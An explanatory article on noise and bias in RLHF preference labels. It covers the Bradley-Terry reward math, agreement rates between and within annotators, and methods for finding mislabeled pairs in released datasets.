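# Label noise and annotator bias in the preference data used for RLHF

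## How a preference label becomes a reward, and how it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. It suits goals that people can recognize more easily than define, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The recorded choice is a preference label, and the person who makes it is a labeler (many papers write "annotator"). A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these labels to give any response a numerical score. Training then adjusts the AI system to produce responses that score well.

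The current method dates back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), which applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to choose. ChatGPT later made RLHF famous. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLHF as one of several stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant.

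RLHF gets its information about what people want from preference labels. Some labels are mistakes, some reflect biases that many labelers share, and some may not express a settled preference.

### From a click to a score

MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 response pairs, includes two responses to the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" The first discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the second says in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reprints the pair as a case where labelers disagreed over length. Four people judged each MultiPref pair, and each could call a tie or mark the winner as slightly or significantly better.

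Most of the detail in a labeler's answer disappears before training. Lambert notes that some early RLHF projects used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, then reduced each answer to a choice between two responses. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) lists the minimum contents of a preference dataset: a prompt, two responses and a mark showing which one won. The winner is called "chosen", which means only that it beat the other response, and both may be wrong. Christiano and colleagues kept slightly more information by storing a tie as half a vote for each clip, though they threw out pairs that the labeler could not compare.

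Turning these records into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every response a true score and makes the outcome of a comparison depend only on the gap g between the two scores:

P(better response wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if the gap is 3. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

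The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. For each label, training computes the reward margin m, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and then the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) ]

The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the other, and 1.31 when it scores it one point below. Each label pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the other's, with a force equal to the probability the reward model gave to the opposite outcome. Suppose the better response wins 73% of many similar comparisons. At a fitted gap of 1, each win widens the gap with a force of 0.27 and each loss narrows it with a force of 0.73. Because wins make up 73% of the labels and losses 27%, the total force is the same in both directions (0.73 × 0.27) and the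 gap stays at 1. The reward model can therefore learn the size of the gap from labels that record only which response won.

In the last step, the language model, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a separate reward model. Its method, DPO, applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model itself and uses the change in each response's probability since the start of training as its score. Best-of-N uses a reward model but leaves the language model unchanged. It generates N responses and selects the one that the reward model scores highest.

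### What a wrong label does to the score

When the true reward gap between two responses is 1, annotators pick the worse one 27% of the time. "Wrong" labels are therefore expected on close pairs and aren't necessarily anyone's mistake.

These expected reversals are common. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) calculated how often labels match the true order when one language model writes both responses and their true scores follow a bell curve. With a standard deviation of one point, only about 67.5% of labels match. With a standard deviation of a little over three points, 84% do.

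In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) got nearly the same result from actual AI responses. They took 300,000 pairs and scored every response with a large "gold" reward model, one whose scores an experiment treats as the truth. Then they labeled the pairs twice without human annotators, once by always picking the response with the higher score and once by drawing the winner at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The two sets of labels differed on 33.6% of pairs.

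Suppose an experimenter swaps the winner and loser in 10% of the labels, chosen at random. For the pair with a gap of 1, the better response is recorded as the winner if it won and the label was kept, or if it lost and the label was swapped. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269, or about 68.5%. A win rate of 68.5% corresponds to a gap of log(0.685 / 0.315), or about 0.78.

For any true win rate p and flip rate f, the recorded win rate is

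1/2 + (1 − 2f)(p − 1/2).

As long as f is below one half, the factor (1 − 2f) is positive and the better response keeps winning more than half of its comparisons. So the order survives any random flip rate below 50%, while the gap shrinks:

| Labels flipped at random | Fitted gap when the true gap is 1 | Fitted gap when the true gap is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.83 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.76 |
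| 40% | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

Flipped labels shrink wide score gaps the most. With 10% of labels flipped, no response can win more than 90% of the time, so no fitted gap can exceed 2.2 however lopsided the pair. The gaps also stop adding up. If A beats B by one point and B beats C by one point, the flipped labels imply two gaps of 0.78, which sum to 1.55, but direct comparisons of A with C imply a gap of 1.42. No single set of scores fits all three gaps, so the reward model's scores are a compromise between them.

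How much the shrinkage matters depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-N picks the response with the highest score, so shrinkage does no harm as long as the order is right. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly for this kind of use. Shrinkage has more effect on a policy trained with a drift penalty. With the penalty weight set to 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by 2.7, while a gap of 0.78 multiplies them by 2.2. When Shen and colleagues trained reward models on flipped labels, the predicted probabilities moved toward 50% but the ranking stayed mostly the same. A developer who knows the flip rate can in principle adjust the loss to undo the shrinkage.

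The guarantee about order holds only for win rates over many comparisons, and reward models almost never get many comparisons of the same pair. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public leaderboard on which 130 language models were each compared more than 26,000 times on average. A response in a preference dataset is typically compared with one other response, once. The reward model therefore has to pool evidence from similar pairs, and it can go wrong wherever the similarity is misleading.

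Random flipping is only one way to model unreliable labeling. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates a noisier labeler by halving every gap. If the labeler used to get a pair right 90% of the time, accuracy on that pair falls to 75%, but the labeler still gets very lopsided pairs right almost every time. By contrast, Christiano and colleagues had assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, however obvious the pair, because human error does not vanish on easy questions. Half of those random answers pick the right clip anyway, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%.

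### Six kinds of corruption

The simplest kind of error is a slip, where a labeler prefers the response on the left but forgets which side it was on and clicks the one on the right. Slips are equally likely on every pair. Researchers call this random noise, and the table above describes it.

Other errors are more common on hard pairs, a pattern called instance-dependent noise. Zhang and colleagues reprint a prompt that asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. One response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and does not answer the question, but a labeler who doesn't know the mathematics could easily prefer it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats this kind of noise as typical of preference data, since complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. The order of the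 two responses stays correct on every pair where the error rate is below one half, but it reverses on questions that most labelers get wrong.

A shared bias pushes many labelers in the same direction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeler who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. If the worse response in the earlier pair, with a true gap of 1, sounds more confident and every labeler unknowingly adds two points for this, the gap they respond to becomes −1. They then choose the worse response 73% of the time, and the reward model learns the wrong order. Hiring more people and taking a majority vote makes the error more likely, since five such labelers would pick the worse response about 88% of the time.

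Annotators also disagree because they want different things. One reader of the necklace answers likes the long list of considerations and another finds it tiresome, and neither has made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues judged that such factors, including length, technical complexity and ambiguous prompts, influenced over 75% of the disagreements they examined. They based that estimate on a small sample they coded by hand, and the coders agreed with each other only moderately. Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that a dissenting label is usually a mistake.

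Tampering requires someone with a motive, such as a labeler who wants to promote a brand of headphones. That labeler could pick the response that mentions the brand whenever one does, and label all other pairs honestly. Very few labels would be flipped overall, but the reward model would be trained on labels that almost always favor the brand when it appears.

The last kind of label has no settled preference behind it. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "non-attitude" from opinion research for an answer by someone who has no opinion on the matter, which leaves nothing to learn from the label. Their example is a labeler who gives very different ratings to a routine greeting. They distinguish this from a constructed preference, which a person forms while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind. Someone who picks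 A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a constructed preference can be defensible. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice, raise the question of how many labels are non-attitudes.

Experiments often treat several of these problems as one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) flips a fixed share of labels at random to represent human annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Random flips are a fair model of slips but a poor model of subjective judgment, which varies from person to person but may be consistent within one person.

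### Why one label per pair hides the difference

Imagine asking a large crowd about one pair and finding that 60% of the clicks go to response A. At least five different situations would produce that result:

| What lies behind the clicks | Clicks for A | Same person answers alike when asked twice | People who would press "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone finds A slightly better, and each click is a 60/40 draw | 60% | 52% | 0% |
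| Everyone firmly prefers A, and 40% of clicks are slips | 60% | 52% | 0% |
| B is better, but a shared liking for long answers tilts each click 60/40 toward A | 60% | 52% | 0% |
| 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% firmly prefer A, and the rest have no preference and click at random | 60% | 60% | 80% |

A dataset with one anonymous label per pair records a single click for each pair, not the 60%, so the reward model has to estimate the odds from other pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula does not help to choose between the rows, because it is consistent with more than one source of randomness. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that each labeler is entirely consistent and that labelers differ in personal bias. They add that the same formula follows if the randomness is in the comparison itself.

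Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that more data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Anonymous either-or labels determine the average lean toward A, but they leave a range of possible values for how much people steadily disagree and for how many had no preference that the form allowed them to express. Showing the same person the same pair twice reveals how much steady disagreement there is, and an abstain button reveals how many people had no preference they could express. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) contains a related proof that a broad class of statistical methods cannot reliably estimate how much preferences vary between people without information about who gave which label. In the wider literature on label noise, *InstanT* (2023) states that learning an error rate specific to one item requires three informative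 labels for that item.

Repeated labels and an abstain button distinguish the last two rows of the table from the rest, but the first three rows remain identical in every column. Telling a weak preference from a slip or a shared bias requires an independent judgment of which response is better.

### Wrong by which standard

Every noise rate presupposes such an idea. Researchers use four main standards, and the same label can pass one and fail another.

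A mathematician is the natural judge of the number theory question because they can show why one of the responses is wrong, but no one has comparable authority on the necklace question.

The most common substitute for a known correct label is the majority vote of several labelers, which Zhang and colleagues describe as standard practice in reward modeling. Majority voting filters out slips well, but it also counts every minority taste as an error and any bias that most labelers share as correct. Agreement between labelers, which Shen and colleagues cite at around three in four for two early projects, has the same limit, because labelers who agree can all be wrong.

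A gold reward model gives experimenters a clean label for every pair at little cost, but its scores usually derive from human labels too. Aouad and colleagues, for example, used a gold reward model from a series in which an earlier model was trained on HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets in which Zhang and colleagues catalogued disagreements.

The fourth standard is the labeler's own later judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues favor tests of this kind because, they argue, a real preference should hold steady over time and across equivalent wordings. They acknowledge that labelers can still consistently answer the wrong question. If one labeler takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can repeat the same verdict for months without judging what the developer meant.

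Whether a preference label is wrong depends on the standard used to judge it. If one labeler picks the short necklace answer today and again next month, while the other three pick the long one, the label is a flip by majority vote but correct by the labeler's own judgment. Similarly, the 33.6% that Aouad and colleagues report is the share of labels that disagree with the gold model's ranking, but none of the labels are wrong when judged against the Bradley-Terry model that generated them.

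## How often labelers agree with each other and with themselves

Researchers can check preference labels without knowing the right answers by having two people judge the same pair of responses and seeing whether their choices match. The developers of several early RLHF datasets did this, and later papers cite their results as measures of label quality. The results are hard to compare because each project compared judgments from different kinds of people and offered them different options.

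### Agreement between people

The lowest well-known agreement rate comes from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two responses at each turn. In one task they chose the more helpful response, and in another they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic researchers then labeled about 320 of the same comparisons and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen at random.

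Bai and colleagues called this agreement poor but suspected the sample was unrepresentative. Their reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices several percentage points less accurately on those 320 comparisons than on the full test set. The way Anthropic managed the work probably lowered agreement too. It selected crowdworkers for their writing quality and let them decide what "helpful" meant. It didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses with links that didn't work. A researcher who tried those links would rightly have disagreed with the labels.

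*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports higher agreement for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to help select about 40 contractors. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. The paper also cites 73% agreement, plus or minus four points, between researchers on OpenAI's earlier summarization project. All three figures measure agreement between peers, whereas Anthropic's measures agreement between crowdworkers and the researchers who designed the task. That difference could account for much of the gap between 63% and 73%.

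Another widely used error rate is actually a rate of disagreement between labelers. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) states that 19–37% of crowdworkers' preferences on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for testing chatbots, are noisy, meaning that they disagree with the ground truth. It cites *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which didn't measure errors. The MT-Bench labelers in that study weren't crowdworkers but 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom the paper treats as experts. On the first part of each question, two labelers agreed 81% of the time if both picked a winner, and 63% of the time if ties counted as a third possible answer. Subtracting these rates from 100% gives 19% and 37%.

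The same labelers therefore produced both ends of the range, and the treatment of ties alone changed their agreement by 18 points. MT-Bench's 63% also represents stronger agreement than Anthropic's 63%, because random choices would match a third of the time with MT-Bench's three possible answers and half the time with Anthropic's two. The MT-Bench labelers covered nearly 45% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement, compared with 26% for the people in Anthropic's comparison.

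Ties affect measured agreement just as much when other people relabel HH-RLHF. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) gave 720 of its comparisons to 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. Two people labeled each comparison, and they could choose "no preference". They gave the same answer 59% of the time, which is lower than Anthropic's result, but they picked opposite responses only 19% of the time. In the other 22% of cases, only one person had a preference. These figures imply that when both people had a preference, they agreed about 72% of the time, roughly as often as InstructGPT's labelers.

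All these numbers come from labelers judging models that have long been out of use, and agreement could well be lower on the output of better models. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted people's choices less accurately when both responses scored highly, and one of their explanations was that good responses are harder to tell apart.

Developers now often use language models as judges, and their raw agreement rates are at least as high as people's. GPT-4 agreed with Zheng and colleagues' labelers 85% of the time when ties were left out, slightly more often than the labelers agreed with each other. On the 300 pairs in *TaP* (2025), agreement was close to 80% between people, reached 90% between a person and a model, and exceeded 90% between models. But a consistent judge can still be a poor one. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open-weight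 models scored 300 responses three times each. One gave the same score all three times for 97% of the responses and the other for 92%, but their scores correlated only weakly with people's (0.28 and 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match). GPT-4 was less consistent, giving the same verdict only 65% of the time when Zheng and colleagues showed it two similar answers in both orders.

### From agreement to an error rate

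If two labelers agree on 63% of either-or questions, the share of wrong labels can still differ from 37%, because only one labeler can be wrong when they disagree and both may be wrong when they agree.

Getting from agreement to an error rate takes assumptions. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each labeler gets it wrong with the same probability e. Suppose also that errors are independent, so that one labeler's mistake on a pair makes the other's no more or less likely. Two labelers then agree when both are right or both are wrong, and the agreement rate A is

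A = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e, and assuming that labelers are right more often than not, gives

e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

With A = 0.63, the term 2A − 1 is 0.26 and its square root is 0.51, so e is about 0.245. On these assumptions, about one label in four is wrong. The same calculation for the other either-or figures gives:

| Comparison | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 24.5% |
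| InstructGPT: training labelers with each other | 72.6% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI summarization: researchers with each other | 73% | 16.1% |
| InstructGPT: held-out labelers with each other | 77.3% | 13.1% |
| MT-Bench: mostly graduate students, ties left out | 81% | 10.6% |

These figures are illustrations more than estimates, because their assumptions are doubtful. For example, the two groups of labelers in HH-RLHF probably didn't have equal error rates, since the researchers presumably made fewer mistakes than the crowdworkers. If the researchers were wrong 10% of the time, the crowdworkers must have been wrong 34% of the time to produce 63% agreement. If the researchers were never wrong, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%. Gao and colleagues' range comes from subtracting agreement from 100%, which is correct only if one of the two labelers is never wrong.

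Independence is an even less plausible assumption, since labelers tend to make mistakes on the same hard pairs. Suppose that 26% of pairs are clear enough that everyone labels them correctly, and the other 74% are so hard that everyone guesses. Two labelers then agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the hard ones, or 63% of the total, but each is wrong on half of the hard ones, or 37% of the total. If both labelers have the same chance of error on any given pair, and that chance never exceeds one half, 63% agreement implies an error rate between 24.5% and 37%, with this example at the upper end.

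Agreement rates alone can't show how many labels are wrong, because labelers who share a bias can agree perfectly on a false answer. Labelers can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. If there is no right answer, and on every pair about three-quarters of people prefer one response while the rest prefer the other, two people will agree about 63% of the time. Software that estimates the share of wrong labels in a dataset therefore has to rely on assumptions about whether labelers share biases and whether each pair has a right answer. To distinguish errors from differences in preference, researchers need to know why labelers disagree.

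### What labelers disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied why labelers disagree in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and a person's preference between two responses is the difference between the scores they gave them. The most widely used version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues obtained and released the individual judgments.

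"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" counts a pair of responses as "diverging" if labelers preferred different responses and at least one labeler had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one labeler thought the first response was significantly better and at least one other thought the second was.

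The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of divergence, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
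| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

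For example, the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" can be read in several ways. One response described itself as a reliable database server, while the other displayed a database's command prompt and waited for input. Both did what the user asked, in a sense.

Mistakes in the responses, which some labelers may have missed or thought unimportant, contributed to only 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Zhang and colleagues estimated that factors such as style and ambiguity contributed to over 75% of disagreements, and concluded that most disagreement reflects individual preferences.

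The estimate probably overstates how much the researchers know about the labelers. They inferred the causes of disagreement from the text of the responses, without asking the labelers. Two long AI responses nearly always differ in style somewhere, so a reader looking for a stylistic reason will usually find one. The researchers also classified only pairs that labelers disagreed on, so it is unclear how often the same differences appear in pairs that labelers agreed on.

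Whatever its cause, the disagreement gets lost in training. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the majority's choices and, separately, on every individual judgment. Both kinds of model favored one response about as decisively when labelers disagreed as when they agreed. A language model trained on those rewards would learn to give the responses one side prefers, as if everyone agreed. They also built reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. These were better at distinguishing pairs that labelers disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

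If disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, their traits should predict some of it. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and more educated, male or liberal people gave lower ones. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits, while the content of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues see a systematic signal in the small share, and point out that most of the variation was bound to lie between prompts. But a questionnaire misses most of what makes people differ, and it can't distinguish a firm but unusual opinion from an answer that would change the next day.

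### Asking the same person twice

The direct way to measure how often labelers agree with themselves is to have them judge the same output twice. Few preference datasets include such repeated judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that come close, PluriHarms and PRISM. In PRISM, people scored the responses they received in conversations with AI models.

Both datasets contain ratings on scales of about 100 points, and neither analysis uses choices between two responses. The PluriHarms ratings are of prompts alone, without responses. Li and colleagues selected those prompts to provoke disagreement, aiming for nearly two-thirds to fall in the middle three of eleven harm levels. The results are therefore indirect evidence about preference labels, on harder material than usual.

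Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, which is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

The PRISM figure includes cases where labelers did not contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses, and the task asks labelers to score different responses differently when they differ in quality. The figure also depends heavily on which pairs the analysis includes. In an appendix, the inconsistency rate is 55% for a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs with the same similarity threshold.

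The most informative PRISM cases are the 44 in which the prompt, the response and the model were the same. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. In one example, a user wrote "Hello", the AI replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the same person scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four categories:

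- They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, where they saw no plausible basis for a preference. The "Hello" exchange is one. Another is an accurate answer about whether it's acceptable to bury a geocache, which one person scored 89 and 15.
- They classified 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, where a person could reasonably judge the response in more than one way. One person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which might seem balanced or evasive.
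- They put 4 (9%) down to measurement artifacts such as careless reading. In one case the AI merely repeated the user's words, and the same person scored this 47 and 1.
- They classified 1 (2%) as a genuine preference that was still forming. It concerned an AI that agreed with a political statement about insurrection, and the scores were 63 and 85.

The repeated scores are data, but Ghafouri and colleagues assigned the categories by judgment. They considered the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, the number of competing criteria and whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They take this pattern as support for their categories, but it follows almost automatically from asking whether a stable preference about a greeting is plausible. Some of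 these cases also have a simpler explanation, which is that a person may always find a greeting fine but have no idea what number "fine" should get. That person would still easily choose the greeting over a rude reply. The geocache scores of 89 and 15 could just as easily come from a misreading, which would make them an artifact.

The 44 cases can't show how common any of this is, as the researchers acknowledge. They selected cases whose scores differed by at least 15 points, and they give no count of identical exchanges that people scored consistently. They also acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently.

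PluriHarms has no identical repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether people respond to wording. The 673 observations come from just seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words, and counted a gap of more than 30 points between the two ratings as strongly inconsistent. They judged one prompt to be more harmful in each of the other four pairs, and counted an observation as strongly inconsistent if the less harmful prompt was rated more harmful by over 15 points. They found 78 strongly inconsistent observations (11.6%), 47 on the equivalent pairs and 31 on the other four.

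One person gave a score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Another gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a stray cat, but 6 to a more graphic version.

The first example shows inconsistency only if the two requests are equivalent. On average, people rated the reactor prompts 79.6 and 64.7, so the group saw the second as less dangerous, perhaps because maximizing power output sounds like a legitimate engineering goal. On a pair of harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% of people were strongly inconsistent, compared with 24% on the reactor pair. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse. In a follow-up survey, two of 15 people (about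 13%) shifted their ratings by at least 15 points between wordings that the researchers considered equivalent.

### Does inconsistency push ratings in one direction?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that unstable answers don't cancel out in a large sample, as they mostly would if they were random. They had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and kept the assignments on which all three agreed. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. People with less variation than the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than people with more. The correlation between variation and average harm rating was −0.65.

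This finding is weaker than the one from repeated scores because it involves no repeated items. It measures how much a person's ratings vary across prompts on the same theme. Li and colleagues wrote prompts ranging from mild to severe, so a careful rater's scores should vary. A person who rates almost everything about child harm close to 100 will look both consistent and strict, which alone could account for part of the 13-point difference.

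The researchers then simulated labeling teams by repeatedly drawing five people and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with teams drawn from everyone, teams drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and teams drawn only from the less consistent half differed on 11.

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. That number appears to be the sum of two results, since 17 plus 11 is 28, or 18.7% of 150. Removing the less consistent half of annotators by itself flipped 17 verdicts, or 11%. Many prompts were deliberately borderline, so a modest shift in average ratings could flip their verdicts. The simulation can't show that the new verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering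 would improve a reward model.

Screening labelers in advance probably wouldn't help much, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how consistent people were. Ghafouri and colleagues reject inattention as a full explanation, because people who had passed attention checks were still inconsistent.

### Repeated choices between two responses

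The closest test of actual preference labels comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like it when an AI assistant uses what it remembers about them. Participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one that drew on personal memories and one that didn't. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

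They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The strength of the original preference made a difference:

| Original preference | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

About a quarter of strong preferences did not reappear after three days, even though the conditions should have favored stable answers. The questions were the participants' own, and the researchers had picked pairs of responses that differed substantially. The 24 mismatches include some cases where participants answered "about the same" the second time rather than reversing their preference.

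With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error on the 68% would be about 11 points either way even if the comparisons were independent. They come from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is larger. The slight preferences could be no better than chance. In response to the result, the researchers restricted their reward model to strong preferences, which left 291 pairs.

The formula for agreement between two people also applies to one person answering twice. If each participant had a fixed preference and slipped independently each time, 68% agreement would mean a slip on one choice in five. That is a higher rate than the formula implies for InstructGPT's labelers, who judged other people's prompts and whose answers were compared with someone else's. Differences in the task and the tie option could explain this, but the result doesn't support the idea that people agree with themselves much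 more often than with each other.

Dsouza and Kovatchev had each annotator judge the same material in two ways, by choosing between two responses and by scoring each response separately from 1 to 5, at different times and in a different order. The preference implied by a person's scores matched that person's direct choice 60% of the time, while two different people's direct choices matched 59% of the time. If "no preference" counts as compatible with either side, the figures are 88% within a person and 81% between people. Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that the two formats measure somewhat different things. Most pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format did not cause it in the other.

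This casts some doubt on the view that labelers disagree mainly because their tastes differ. If stable differences in taste explained most disagreement, labelers should agree with themselves far more often than with each other. None of these studies tested this properly by having the same labelers make the same pairwise choices twice and comparing self-agreement with agreement between labelers.

When labelers in Zheng and colleagues' study disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgment. The labelers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

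People may be more consistent with themselves on other kinds of labeling. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person sorted news articles by topic and later sorted them again without seeing the first labels. The two rounds had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.93 on the same test.

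Sorting news by topic has a clearer criterion than judging which response is better, and this may be why the answers stayed consistent. But one person is too few to tell how much of the difference comes from the task, and the score doesn't convert directly into the share of choices that person repeated.

Measuring how often labelers agree with themselves would not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. By their calculation, adding 500 repeats to a project of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each would raise the cost from $5,000 to $5,250.

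## Finding wrong labels in released datasets, and cleaning them

Most released preference datasets have only one label per pair, and nobody can ask the original labelers again. Researchers therefore look for labels that conflict with other evidence, such as the rest of the dataset, a small set of trusted labels or a new human judgment. This always turns up some suspect labels, but it is harder to tell how many of them are wrong.

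### Labels that contradict the rest of the data

A reward model sometimes prefers the response that a label rejected, even though it trained on that label, because the labels on many similar pairs favor the opposite choice. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used this to test labels in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the ten reward margins (the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's) for every pair. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning that the models on average gave the rejected response a higher reward.

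In one of these pairs, the user asks how to study efficiently. The chosen response is "That's a tough one" and the rejected one gives a paragraph of sensible advice. The pair's average margin is −5.86. The margin is almost exactly zero for a pair in which both responses ask what kind of running program the user wants. It is 9.16 for a pair in which the chosen response refuses to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one supplies it.

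Wang and colleagues then sorted the training pairs by average margin, split them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group alone. Models trained on the two lowest groups, the bottom 20% of the data, did worse than chance on validation pairs. Models trained on the next two groups performed at about chance, and those trained on the other six did better. Accuracy improved when they flipped the labels in the bottom 20% and trained again. They also had GPT-4 label a separate validation set, sorted in the same way. Its labels matched 16% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, 54% where margins were near zero, and 96% among the 500 with the highest.

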